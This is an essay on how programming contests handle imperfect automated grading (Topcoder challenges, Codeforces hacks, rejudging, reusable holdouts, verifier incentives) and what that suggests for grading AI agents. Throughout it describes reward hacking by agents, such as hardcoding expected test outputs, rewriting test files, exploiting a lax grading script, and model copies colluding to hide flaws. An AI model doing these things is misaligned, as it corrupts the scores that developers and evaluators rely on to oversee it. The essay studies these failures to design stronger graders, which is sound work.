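# Contest challenge rounds as a model for grading AI agents that may game their graders

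## How contests grade programs, and the grading problem in AI

Programming contests and AI laboratories both have to score large numbers of programs automatically, and no automatic score covers everything the task setters want. A contest organiser wants a program that gives the right answer on every input the problem allows, but the judging computer can run it on only some of those inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Contests have developed procedures for dealing with this problem over more than twenty years. Organisers keep tests secret, contestants earn points for finding inputs that make each other's programs fail, and organisers regrade old submissions when a test turns out to be faulty.

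AI developers face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. A grader turns the agent's work into a score, and can be a set of tests, a script, a second model, or a person. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that sorts dates, and grades the repair with ten tests. The agent may repair the function, but it may instead write code that just returns the ten expected answers it found in the test file, or change the test file so that it always reports success. All three approaches can earn full marks. Reward hacking, or gaming the grader, means scoring well in a way the grader's designer did not intend. A wrong solution graded as right is a false accept, and a right solution graded as wrong is a false reject.

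Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change the model's behaviour. The model attempts the same task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date-sorting task, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Two attempts pass by repairing the function, one passes by copying out the expected answers, and five fail, so the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 in the update, and each failing attempt gets a weight of −0.375. The copied answers get the same weight as the real repairs because the calculation uses only the score. Over thousands of tasks, a shortcut that works often and is easier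 to find than a real solution can become the model's usual approach.

An RL grader is a grader whose scores train a model in this way. People also use graders in capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, but they report those scores without training on them. If a false accept inflates an evaluation score, the evaluator can regrade the stored answers and publish a corrected score. A false accept in training has already changed the model by the time someone discovers it. Correcting the score does not undo that change, so the developer has to return to an earlier copy of the model or train it further with a better grader. Similar graders also score a model repeatedly during training, which gives it many more chances to find a weakness by chance.

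### A Topcoder match

Topcoder made challenges a familiar part of programming contests. It has since ended its annual tournament, the Topcoder Open, although Ioana was still announcing ordinary Topcoder matches on a rival site in May 2024. The tournament used nearly the same format as those matches, and its rules describe in full how challenges work.

A match begins with the coding phase. Under Topcoder's 2020 tournament rules, every contestant got the same three problems, at three levels of difficulty, and had 75 minutes in an online round or 85 minutes on site. The clock for each problem started when the contestant opened it, and a faster solution earned more points. Any submission that compiled received its points at once, so the score at this stage measured speed and gave almost no indication of whether the program was correct.

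The challenge phase came next and lasted 15 minutes online or 10 on site. Before the round, the organisers had randomly divided the contestants into rooms of at most 25. Contestants could challenge the program of anyone else in their room by supplying a valid input on which it failed. A successful challenger gained 50 points, and the program's author lost all the points for that problem. An unsuccessful challenger lost 25. The rules for the 2023 tournament had the same point values and time limits for challenges (Topcoder, 2022).

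The match ended with system testing, in which Topcoder ran every program that had survived the challenges on a common set of inputs. A contestant whose program gave a single wrong output lost all the points for that problem. Contestants could challenge only programs in their own room, but Topcoder added the inputs from successful challenges to the common set. If one contestant showed that a rival's program failed on an empty list, programs in every other room then had to handle an empty list too.

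Topcoder's Unused Code Rule also barred contestants from padding a submission with material that played no part in the solution. Challenges depend on people reading each other's code in a few minutes, and padding makes that harder.

### Hacks on Codeforces

Codeforces, a contest site that Mike Mirzayanov founded in Russia, moved the challenges into the coding time and called them hacks. Under the formal rules Mirzayanov posted, a standard round lasts two hours, has five problems, and puts about 40 contestants in a room. The site immediately judges each submission on a small number of preliminary tests, or pretests. If the program fails, the contestant sees the number of the first failed pretest and can try again. If it passes, the contestant gets provisional points and can either leave the problem open, keeping the right to resubmit, or lock it.

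A contestant who locks a problem can no longer resubmit it, but may read the solutions to it from the same room and try to hack them. A hack is a test that the hacker types in or produces with a short generator program. The hacker gains 100 points if the hack succeeds and loses 50 if it fails, the same two-to-one ratio as at Topcoder. A later user's guide by qwexd gives the same values. After a successful hack, the victim's points for the problem fall to zero, but a victim who has not locked the problem can repair the program and submit it again, this time against the pretests plus the hack. After the round, the site runs each contestant's last surviving program on the main set of tests, and the contestant keeps the points only if it passes them all.

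Hackers have an advantage over the author of a fixed set of tests because they read the program before choosing an input. A commenter under qwexd's guide names two common targets. One is code that relies on imprecise functions for square roots and powers, which a hacker can attack with values just below a perfect square. The other is hashing, which uses a formula to sort data into numbered slots. If the formula is predictable, a hacker can construct data that all land in one slot and slow the program until it exceeds the time limit. A test author who had never seen the formula would be unlikely to think of such an input.

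Some contestants have looked for ways to game the hackers. During a round, opponents may read a solution in a special window and retype it, but the rules forbid copying it by technical means such as text recognition. In the comments on the formal rules, one person asked about a program that derived its random numbers from a string of more than 1,000 characters, which no opponent would retype in time. The rules ban code written to be hard to understand, but another commenter thought the trick was legal because anyone could see what the program did.

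Contests use isolation and penalties, rather than hacks, to deal with attacks on the judging system itself. The rules bar submissions from using the network, starting other programs or changing file permissions, and a contestant who deliberately tries to destabilise the judging faces disqualification. An agent that rewrites its test file is making this kind of attack, which is different from submitting a program whose wrong answers a counterexample can expose.

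Rounds for less experienced contestants (Divisions 3 and 4) and Educational rounds postpone hacking until after the contest. For the next 12 hours, anyone may read and copy any solution, run it on their own computer and submit a test against it, even if they didn't solve the problem. As qwexd explains, these open hacks earn no points. When the period ends, the site reruns all submissions with the new tests included. N29's announcement of Round 1054, a recent Division 3 contest, describes the same arrangement, with preliminary tests during the round and 12 hours of open hacks afterward.

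Hacking during the round has become less important in the top divisions. Contestants report that coordinators now ask authors to make the pretests as strong as the final tests, which leaves fewer wrong programs to find. Several contestants have asked Codeforces to move all hacking to the hours after the contest.

Uphacking extends the search to solutions from finished contests. When MikeMirzayanov introduced it, Division 1 contestants could try to break any solution from almost any contest for a week after the contest ended. A test that breaks a solution is automatically added to the problem's permanent set. The verdict on a broken practice submission changes to "hacked", but submissions made during the contest keep their verdicts, so the standings don't change.

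Uphacking came with a ban on attacking solutions that contain a deliberate mistake. Without the ban, a user could write a program that fails on one arbitrary input, hack it, and add a test for an error nobody would make by accident. Mirzayanov said uphacking was not open to everyone because of this risk. When users asked for a public ranking of hackers or points on their profiles, one commenter objected that this would encourage people to hack solutions "created by mistake", and that the extra tests would slow the site down. Points would also reward anyone who planted a broken solution in order to hack it.

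### One flawed program through a round

An invented problem shows how the stages fit together. The input is a list of 2 to 1,000 whole numbers, each between −1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000. The program must print the largest sum of two numbers from different places in the list. The problem is worth 500 points at the start and loses 2 points a minute.

Petra submits a program after 10 minutes. It tries every pair and keeps the best sum so far in a variable that starts at 0. Every pretest happens to contain a pair with a positive sum, so the program passes and she receives 480 provisional points. But if every number in the list is negative, no pair beats the starting value and the program wrongly prints 0.

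Oleg, in the same room, has solved the problem too. He locks it, opens Petra's code and notices the starting value. He first tries a list with a single number, which the site rejects because the problem statement requires at least two. He loses no points for this. His second hack is the list −5, −3. The right answer is −8, but Petra's program prints 0, so Oleg gains 100 points and Petra's score on the problem drops from 480 to zero. If Oleg had misread the code and sent a list that her program handled correctly, he would have lost 50 points.

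Petra has not locked the problem. She learns that someone has hacked her solution, and she works out the cause without seeing the input. She replaces the starting value of 0 with −1,000,000,000, the smallest number the statement allows, and resubmits at minute 40. The problem is now worth 500 − 80 = 420 points, and she loses another 50 for her earlier submission, so she has 370. The new program passes the pretests and Oleg's test.

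Petra's program is still wrong, since two numbers can add up to as little as −2,000,000,000. The organisers have not thought of that case, and none of the final tests contains it. Oleg's list has been added to the final tests, so contestants in other rooms whose programs started from 0 now fail. Petra passes and keeps her 370 points. A few days later, a Division 1 contestant reads her program and uphacks it with a list of two numbers, both −1,000,000,000. Her program prints −1,000,000,000, but the right answer is −2,000,000,000. The new test stays with the problem, so anyone who submits Petra's program as practice will fail, but her contest result does not change.

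Oleg's counterexample eliminated one error but still allowed a narrower one, which someone else had to find. Petra made both mistakes innocently. In reinforcement learning, a grader that gains tests one at a time may reward the same kind of minimal repair, and training will reinforce it for as long as it passes.

### The validator, the reference solution and the checker

The site judged Oleg's hacks automatically within moments because the problem's authors had written supporting programs in advance. Authors usually write these programs in Polygon, the system for preparing Codeforces rounds.

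A validator checks whether a proposed input obeys the problem's rules. Fefer_Ivan, describing Polygon, says it should be completely formal, accepting a test if and only if the test meets the conditions in the statement. In the invented round, the validator counts the numbers in Oleg's first list, finds one instead of at least two, and rejects the list. I_love_Hoang_Yen notes in a tutorial that Codeforces requires a validator for every problem. The tutorial also mentions invalid tests at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. Without a validator, a hacker could break any program by sending input its author had no duty to handle.

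A reference solution is a trusted program that supplies the right answer for any valid input. It lets a contestant hack by submitting only an input, since the site can run that program to find that the answer for −5, −3 is −8.

That comparison is not enough for problems with more than one correct answer. Suppose the task were to print the positions of the two numbers instead of their sum. On the list 4, 4, 4, any two different positions would be correct, so a program that printed the first and third should not fail just because the reference solution printed the first and second. Such problems need a checker, which here would confirm that the two positions exist and differ, add up the numbers there, and compare the total with the best possible sum.

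These programs produce the three verdicts that qwexd's guide describes. "Invalid input" means the validator rejected the test. "Unsuccessful hacking attempt" means the target passed it. "Successful hacking attempt" means the target gave a wrong answer, ran out of time or failed in some other way.

Each of these programs can contain errors. After an incident that affected a small number of contestants, MikeMirzayanov added a warning to Polygon for cases where the limits in a validator differ from those in the problem statement. Errors in the reference solution are harder to catch, because the site takes its answers as correct. *Situation with Round 421 problem div. 1A/div. 2C* (KAN, 2017) describes a round whose reference solution was wrong even though the organisers had used several testers and had compared it with a brute-force program, which tries every possibility. The brute-force program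 was correct, but the two programs agreed on every input used in the comparison. The error in the reference solution surfaced only when the test set gained a test from a hack, a contestant's attempt to break a rival's program.

*I am very sorry for Codeforces Round 1048 D2D/D1B* describes a different mistake. The problem began as an easier one, with a correct statement and a correct brute-force program. While making it harder, the problem setter deleted a condition that seemed unnecessary and kept the old brute-force method, without noticing that the deletion might have changed the right answers. Comparing the programs didn't reveal the error because both relied on the same misunderstanding of the problem. Two programs can check each other only where their errors are independent. For the same reason, agreement between two AI graders should not be treated as proof, particularly when the models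 have learned from similar data.

### Rejudging

When organisers discover that a test or a rule was wrong, they can correct it and grade the old submissions again, which contestants call rejudging. This happened in Codeforces Round 891, a Division 3 contest, while open hacking was still under way. Contestants worked out the reason in a discussion that I_am_Polish_Girl started after hacks disappeared and the site began testing solutions again. The tests for problem F included queries with x = 0, which the problem statement did not allow. The organisers removed those tests, regraded all submissions and cancelled the hacks that had used x = 0, and hacking then continued. According to one participant, the organisers announced that they had fixed the tests and reverted the illegal hacks.

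The same participant tried to estimate how many submissions had been wrongly rejected by looking at about 40 that had failed test 7, the first test with an illegal query. Roughly six had failed only because of x = 0. The others had also given wrong answers to legal queries in that test, so rejecting them was correct. This was one person's informal sample, but it shows why removing a bad test is not enough. Some failures on it are false rejects and others are real errors, and the only way to tell them apart is to run the programs again on legal inputs.

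Rejudging can also fail contestants who believed they had passed. djm03178 (August 2025) complained in *Hack tests not added for system testing* that the tests from six successful hacks were missing from a round's final tests. The site had added them only for practice submissions, about three minutes after official testing ended. djm03178 expected at least a few hundred more solutions to fail on them, and asked the organisers to withdraw the new ratings and grade everything again.

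That request concerned tests that existed before the results were final. Codeforces doesn't change contest verdicts after an uphack, which is a test found later. Contestants need a result they can rely on, and the ranking would never be final if it changed whenever someone found a new input that broke a solution. The publisher of an AI evaluation has less reason to leave old results unchanged. If a new test shows that a model's accepted answer was wrong, the published score overstates what the model can do, however old the evaluation is.

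### Three mechanisms to assess

Three parts of this system could be used with AI agents. The first, hidden tests, defeats an agent that copies the expected answers to visible tests, as long as the hidden tests check something those answers don't cover. In training, however, each score reveals a little about the hidden tests, and a model may receive a great many scores.

The second is counterexamples from opponents, similar to the work software companies already buy from outsiders through bug bounties. With AI agents, the opponent could be a person or another model, with a budget and a reward for each valid counterexample. The contest version relies on a validator and a reference solution. A developer can write both for the date-sorting function but would struggle to write them for a research report or a piece of advice.

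Rejudging, the third, needs stored work, a corrected grader and someone with authority to replace the old result. An evaluator can have all of these. A developer who finds the fault after a training run can regrade every logged attempt and identify those that were wrongly rewarded, but the model has already learned from the original scores.

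## What theory says about hidden tests and paid challengers

### What a score gives away

How much a grader's verdict reveals about the hidden tests depends on its form. Suppose the hidden tests are 20 yes/no questions and a solver knows none of the answers. If the grader marks each answer right or wrong, one submission reveals all 20 correct answers. The solver can then reverse the wrong ones and get full marks on the second try.

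If the grader returns only the total, the solver can answer yes to everything and then change one answer at a time. The total rises by one if the change was right and falls by one if it was wrong. The first submission and 19 single changes settle 19 questions, and the last answer then follows from the first total, so 20 submissions are always enough. A cleverer strategy might always succeed with fewer, but not with fewer than five. A total can take 21 values, so four totals can distinguish at most 21⁴ = 194,481 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers.

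A solver learns far less from an all-or-nothing verdict. Each failure rules out only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, so a solver who guesses blindly needs about half a million submissions on average and 2²⁰ in the worst case.

Programming contests often use something in between. Under one set of *ACM competition rules*, the judging system runs the tests in order, stops at the first failure and reports that test's number to the contestant. With the 20 questions, a failure at number 7 means the first six answers were right and the seventh was wrong. Each failure reveals at least one answer, so the solver passes after at most 20 failures, or about 10 if the answers are random. Codeforces gives the same hint for its pretests, but its penalty for resubmitting discourages this kind of probing.

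Real tests contain more information than a single yes-or-no answer, but a solver can still probe them one question at a time. For example, a contestant could submit a program that deliberately crashes if every number in the input list is negative, and the verdict would show whether the tests include such a list.

All-or-nothing grading also gets weaker as the solver's knowledge grows. A solver who is sure of 15 of 20 true-or-false answers has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations left to try. Many coding agents are in roughly this position, since they can do most of a task honestly and are unsure about a few cases. The secrecy also makes training harder, because an attempt that gets 19 questions right receives the same zero as one that gets none.

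### How a reused test set goes stale

Statisticians call a hidden test set a holdout and use it to estimate how well a model would do on new cases of the same kind. The estimate is reliable if nobody has used the holdout to build the model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the standard guarantee. If someone fixes k models in advance and scores them on n randomly drawn cases, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 cases and 1,000 models, all the scores are within 3.6 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. With a million models, the margin is only 4.7 points.

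The guarantee disappears once people choose later models based on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a machine learning competition's leaderboard, where entrants submit predicted labels and see how many were right. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. Each of these submissions was slightly better than chance by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages. The result beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the competition's subject.

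In a rough calculation with 4,000 labels, a random submission that scores in the upper half gets about 50.6% right on average. After 400 random submissions, the attacker has about 200 of these, and their majority vote gets about 57% right. The vote still gets 50% on labels that did not contribute to the scores. Rounding the scores helps only if it is as coarse as about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Here that is 1.6 percentage points. At the time, the competition site Kaggle rounded to 0.001 of a percentage point.

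People can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 measurements per case, all random noise. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the holdout, and combined the best 500 into a model. The model was right more than 63% of the time on the same holdout, but did no better than chance on fresh data. Checking each measurement against the holdout is a sensible precaution, but it inflated the final score because the same holdout was then used to test the model.

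### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to use new hidden cases for every query. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, point out, the amount of data then grows in step with the number of queries. Their alternative, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the hidden data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its average score on the training data and on the holdout.
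2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst already knew that number and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

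In the noise experiment, this removed the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 measurements with a real link to the label, the analyst still found a good model. In a coding task, the visible tests could serve as the training data. An agent that solves the task properly would score about the same on the visible and hidden tests, so it would use up none of the budget. Writing code to fit the visible tests would use up one unit each time.

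The proof allows the number of queries to grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) lists this limit as the method's main restriction. The constants are also very large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 100, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 170 million hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser settings and a different kind of noise in the experiment. The practical case for the method therefore rests more on the simulations than on the theorem.

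Blum and Hardt's fix, the Ladder, is simpler and designed for leaderboards. It shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the entrant's best error rate is 30%. A submission with an error rate of 29.5% gets the reply "30%", and one with 28.2% gets "28%", because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. An error rate can fall by a full point at most 100 times, so no more than 100 replies can report an improvement, however often the entrant submits. The rest are repeats, which reveal very little.

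The largest error on the leaderboard then grows only as (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the theorem with the best choice of margin guarantees an error of at most about 22 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The main achievement is that this bound grows slowly, reaching only about 26 points for a million submissions. In the experiments, a version that sets its own margin did far better than the guarantee. Even against an attack adapted to it, its error was no larger than would be expected by chance among that many random submissions.

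Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality with the Ladder in place, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed. The original leaderboard had little overfitting to remove, because ordinary entrants, who averaged about nine submissions per team, were not attacking it.

### Why training is harder than a contest

A training run produces far more scores. If a developer trains on 10,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each and five passes through the set, the grader gives out 400,000 scores, all of which shape the same model. This is like a contest in which one entrant has many accounts. Blum and Hardt assume one account per competitor for the simplest form of their leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that without this assumption, the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the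 number of accounts.

The repairs also withhold information that reinforcement learning uses. If the Ladder gave the same previous best score to all eight attempts at a task, every attempt would equal the group's average and the model would learn nothing from them. Thresholdout reveals more, but a model that often overfits the visible tests would soon exhaust the budget, and the grader would have to stop answering partway through the run.

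However, the 400,000 scores are spread over 10,000 tasks, each with its own hidden tests, so a model gets only 40 tries at any one set and will rarely work out the answers by elimination. Across tasks, it can instead learn a weakness that all the graders share. Suppose the grading script counts a program as correct whenever it exits without an error message. A model that discovers this will score well on the hidden tests and equally well on fresh tests run by the same script. Its score then accurately predicts its results on new tests but doesn't measure whether its programs are correct. Both theorems concern the difference between one sample of tests and another, so neither covers a flaw in the scoring rule.

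They also assume that the hidden cases are independent random draws from the cases of interest. Tests added after successful hacks don't meet this assumption, because an opponent chose each one to break a particular program. These tests are still good for deciding whether a program is correct, but the percentage it passes no longer estimates how often it works on typical inputs.

The bounds don't hold if the agent can read the tests. Dwork and colleagues require that the analyst reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, and the Ladder's proof relies on counting the possible replies. An agent that can open the file with the 20 answers doesn't need the replies. A developer has to prevent that with file permissions and isolation, because rounding the scores or adding noise to them doesn't help once the agent can read the answers.

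### When a challenge pays

A challenger can find flaws that the hidden tests miss, but must think a challenge is worth the effort. With Topcoder's 50-point reward and 25-point penalty, a challenger who is right with probability p has an expected gain of 50p − 25(1 − p) = 75p − 25, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. Codeforces doubles both values, so the break-even point is the same. In general, a challenge with reward R and penalty L has a positive expected gain when p exceeds L/(R + L).

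This calculation applies to someone who has already read the program and suspects a flaw. Whether to start reading depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a reader spots half of all flaws and challenges only when certain. If 30% of solutions are flawed, the reader gains an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5 points per solution read. If 1% are flawed, the average is 0.25 points. A contestant who reads five solutions in the 15-minute challenge phase can expect 37.5 points in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

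The reader's mistakes make matters worse. Suppose the same reader also wrongly sees a flaw in 2% of the correct solutions, and challenges whenever they see one.

| Share of solutions flawed | Points per solution read, no false alarms | Points per solution read, 2% false alarms | Chance that a suspected flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.50 | 7.15 | 91% |
| 10% | 2.50 | 2.05 | 74% |
| 1% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 20% |

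In the last row, the chance that a suspected flaw is real has fallen below 1/3, so this reader should not challenge. The reader is as skilled as before, but there are now so many correct solutions that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real finds.

An organiser could raise the reward. When 1% of solutions are flawed, a successful challenge would have to earn 1,500 points to bring the value of reading back to 7.5 points. A prize of that size would strongly tempt contestants to submit a broken program and have a friend challenge it.

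### The verifier's dilemma

The problem with rare flaws is worse when the people being checked can respond to the checking. If challengers deter all cheating, they find nothing and earn nothing, so they stop looking and cheating becomes profitable again. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* compares this to policing: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." Cryptocurrency researchers call the problem the verifier's dilemma.

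*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the dilemma as a game. An optimistic rollup is a service that processes cryptocurrency transactions in batches, and a batch stands unless someone challenges it within about a week. In Landis's example, the operator and the challenger put down equal deposits. An operator who cheats gains 24 times the deposit if unnoticed and loses the deposit if caught. Checking a batch costs the challenger 1/24 of a deposit, and catching a cheat earns the challenger half a deposit.

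Neither side can settle on a fixed habit, because the challenger loses money by checking if the operator never cheats, and the operator does best by cheating if the challenger never checks. The two are in balance only when neither would gain by changing. For the challenger, this requires the cheating rate times 1/2 to equal 1/24, so the operator cheats on one batch in 12. For the operator, it requires the challenger to skip one batch in 25. Landis's printed solution has the operator honest in 67 cases out of 96, but this is not a balance, because a challenger facing that much cheating would earn more by checking every time. The corrected numbers still support Landis's conclusion that some cheating persists.

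At the balance point, the cheating rate equals the cost of a check divided by the reward for a catch, so cheaper checks or larger rewards would reduce cheating. If the organiser raises only the penalty for cheating, the operator still cheats on one batch in 12 and the challenger checks less often.

Contestants don't write faulty programs on purpose, so challengers don't affect their error rate in this way. AI agents in training are more like Landis's operator. They don't have to reason about the odds, because training makes gaming more common when it earns more reward than honest work and less common when it earns less.

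One of Landis's remedies is to replace paid challengers with random checks. If undetected cheating gains z and getting caught loses s, cheating is worse than honesty when the chance of a check is above z/(z + s). In the example that threshold is 24/25, so random checks save almost nothing. But an AI developer can set the penalty. If it were nine times the gain, checking a little over 10% of attempts would be enough, provided that the checks always caught gaming.

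### Planted errors

Truebit, a system for buying computation over the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, pays challengers for finding errors and plants errors in about one task in 1,000 so that they have something to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, reject two simpler schemes. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check carefully, since they can collect the fee and report no errors. Paying only for errors, without planting any, attracts nobody who expects the work to be correct.

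The solver prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and publishes a fingerprint of each, a short code that fixes the content without revealing it. A random draw then decides whether the solver must present the incorrect answer. The draw combines a secret number the solver fixed in advance with a number the network produces only after the fingerprints are public, so the solver can't know the result before committing to the two answers, and challengers can't know it before deciding whether to object. Anyone who catches a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the correct answer.

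The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find nothing. If checking a task costs $1 and one task in 1,000 has a planted error, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. Customers fund it through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the price of the computation.

The scheme works only if nobody can tell where the planted errors are. To get a false answer accepted, a solver can publish the secret number early. This proves to challengers that the task has no jackpot, so they may skip it. If this happens, Truebit discards the solver's work, destroys half the deposit and pays the other half to whoever reported the leak. Landis raises the related problem that if only certain operators plant errors, challengers will check only those operators.

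In another attack, when the draw called for a planted error, a dishonest solver could make the supposedly correct answer wrong as well. Challengers had no reason to check that answer because they could not win a jackpot on it. In the revised protocol, challengers must decide which of the two answers to challenge before they know which one the solver will present. An AI developer who planted errors only in the code an agent writes would create the same problem, because challengers would have little reason to read the agent's changes to configuration files.

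Planted errors would be easier to use in AI grading than on a public network. A developer can take programs already known to be wrong, mix them with an agent's real attempts, and reward challengers for finding them. If challengers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the developer can estimate that they miss about a fifth of the real ones, but this estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Landis suggests hiding small rewards that anyone who searches properly will find, which would pay challengers for searching without the need for false answers. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes hiring several solvers for each task instead of planting errors. Each solver must submit an answer, so nobody is paid for staying silent, and a disagreement starts a dispute.

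### Settling a dispute by checking one step

A challenge is useful only if someone can decide who is right. In a contest, the validator and the reference solution do this in moments. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) covers the case where the judge lacks the computing power to repeat the work. In its method, called refereed delegation, a client gives the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

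The judge narrows the disagreement to a single step. Suppose the task is to add up 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. Anna says 31 and Boris says 32. The judge asks both for their running total after four numbers, and both say 9, so the disagreement must be in the second half. After six numbers, Anna has 23 and Boris has 24. After five, both have 14. The judge therefore has to do only one sum, 14 + 9 = 23, to see that Boris is wrong.

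Each question halves the range in dispute, so a computation of about a million steps takes 20 questions and one check. Boris can lie about the intermediate totals too, but since he agrees with Anna at the start and disagrees at the end, he must depart from her at some step, and the judge will find that step wrong. For real programs, the parties report a fingerprint of the computer's memory instead of a running total, so that neither can later change what they claimed. Truebit settles its disputes this way, with the network as judge.

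One honest challenger is enough because the judge does not decide by majority vote. If nine servers give the same false answer and one gives the true answer, the honest server wins every dispute. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a working prototype for ordinary Windows programs. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is now used commercially to keep competing parties truthful.

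The method requires a computation that gives the same result every time, a starting point that both sides accept, and steps small enough for the judge to check. A run of a test suite can meet those conditions, so two parties could use the method to settle whether a program passed, but not whether the tests were good enough, since even a weak test suite can be run perfectly. A dispute about the quality of a research report has no agreed list of steps, and debate between models is an attempt to extend the idea to such cases.

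### What collusion does to the guarantee

If all the parties agree on a false answer, no dispute begins and the judge accepts it. The guarantee holds only if at least one honest party has done the work. Teutsch and Reitwießner think this is too much to assume on a large public network, where nobody has a reason to check for free, so Truebit relies on the profit motive.

An opponent who challenges for profit can also be bribed to stay silent. Suppose a Topcoder contestant has a faulty program worth 480 points, and only one opponent has noticed the fault. By challenging, the opponent would gain 50 points and the contestant would lose 480. If they could transfer points, any bribe between 50 and 480 would leave both better off. Competition among challengers makes bribery harder. In a full room of 25, the contestant would have to give all 24 opponents at least 50 points each, or 1,200 in total,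 which is more than the program is worth.

That protection depends on the 24 being separate people. On an anonymous network, one person can be both the solver and several challengers. If the deposit were 10 units and the expected jackpot 1,000, a solver could submit a false answer, challenge it under another name and gain 990. Truebit therefore sets deposits above the expected jackpot. It also halves the total jackpot for each additional challenger, so a person who would win 1,000 under one name gets only 500 under two.

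The halving rule also allows another attack. Someone who finds a planted error can challenge it under 100 names, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing for everyone. Honest challengers leave because the work no longer pays, and the attacker then submits a false answer that nobody checks. As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that challengers choose tasks at random and ignore the history. With an average of five honest challengers per task, the chance that at least one checks the false answer is above 99%.

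The 99% figure holds only if the challengers choose independently, and an AI developer who runs several copies of one model as challengers can't assume they will. If five independent challengers each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it 97% of the time, but if all five have the same blind spots, the chance remains 50%. Copies may also stay silent without a bribe if the developer rewards the solver and challengers for a joint result, because reporting a flaw would reduce the reward for all of them.

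Planted errors can expose challengers who never report anything, because the developer knows which errors they should have found. This works less well against a group of challengers who can tell planted errors from real ones, because they can report every planted error, collect the rewards and stay silent about the real ones.

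## What contest archives and bug bounties record

### A million hacks

By November 2024, Codeforces contestants had made 1,002,339 attempts to break each other's programs, and 393,382 of them had succeeded. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected the records through the site's public data interface and found these hacking attempts in 1,647 of its 1,928 contests.

Most successful hacks made the program print a wrong answer (31.4% of all attempts), and most of the rest made it exceed the time limit (9.1%). In 39.2% of attempts, the hack failed because the program handled the input correctly. The validator rejected 15.4% as invalid, and the last 3.2% had other problems, such as a test generator that crashed. Hort and Moonen report a success rate of 42.1%, which fits these shares, but the rate calculated from their counts is 39.2%.

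Excluding inputs that never ran, about half of the hacking attempts succeeded. That is well above the one-in-three success rate at which hacking breaks even on points, but the comparison is rough because the archive also includes contests with open hacks, which carry no points.

### What the archive leaves out

The published dataset contains 288,617 hacks on 5,578 problems, or about 52 per problem. Hort and Moonen dropped the other 104,765 hacks because the interface abbreviates long inputs. Making a slow program run out of time often requires the longest input the problem allows, so the dataset probably understates how often programs fail this way.

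Source code is much scarcer. Codeforces tells automated programs not to collect submissions, so Hort and Moonen matched the hacks against a collection from 2018. This gave them the code for only 2,196 broken solutions, less than 1% of the number of hacks.

The archive records only successful attacks on targets that hackers chose, so it can't show how common wrong programs are. Suppose 2,000 contestants pass the pretests on a problem and hackers break 50 of their programs. The other 1,950 might all be correct, or several hundred might be wrong in ways nobody looked for, and the archive would be the same in both cases. The archive also has no count of the programs that the final tests rejected, so it can't show what share of the failures after the pretests came from hacks.

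The archive can also miss errors in programs that hackers did break. The uphacking rules that MikeMirzayanov announced let users break each solution only once, so a program with three separate errors leaves a single record.

Easier problems have more hacks in the dataset. Hort and Moonen suggest that Codeforces may have more easy problems, or that the people who solve them may be weaker programmers. The rules of a round also limit hacks on the hardest problems, because a hacker must have solved the problem and share a room with someone else who has, which is uncommon. Problems that start with few tests may attract many easy hacks. A problem with no hacks could have excellent tests, or hackers may not have been interested in it.

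Testing every accepted program avoids this selection. Hort and Moonen cite a study in which Liu and colleagues ran additional, randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They found false accepts on 43.1% of the problems. The share of wrong programs may still have been small. Liu and colleagues released a sample of 3,043 wrong programs, about 0.6% of the total, though the full number could be higher.

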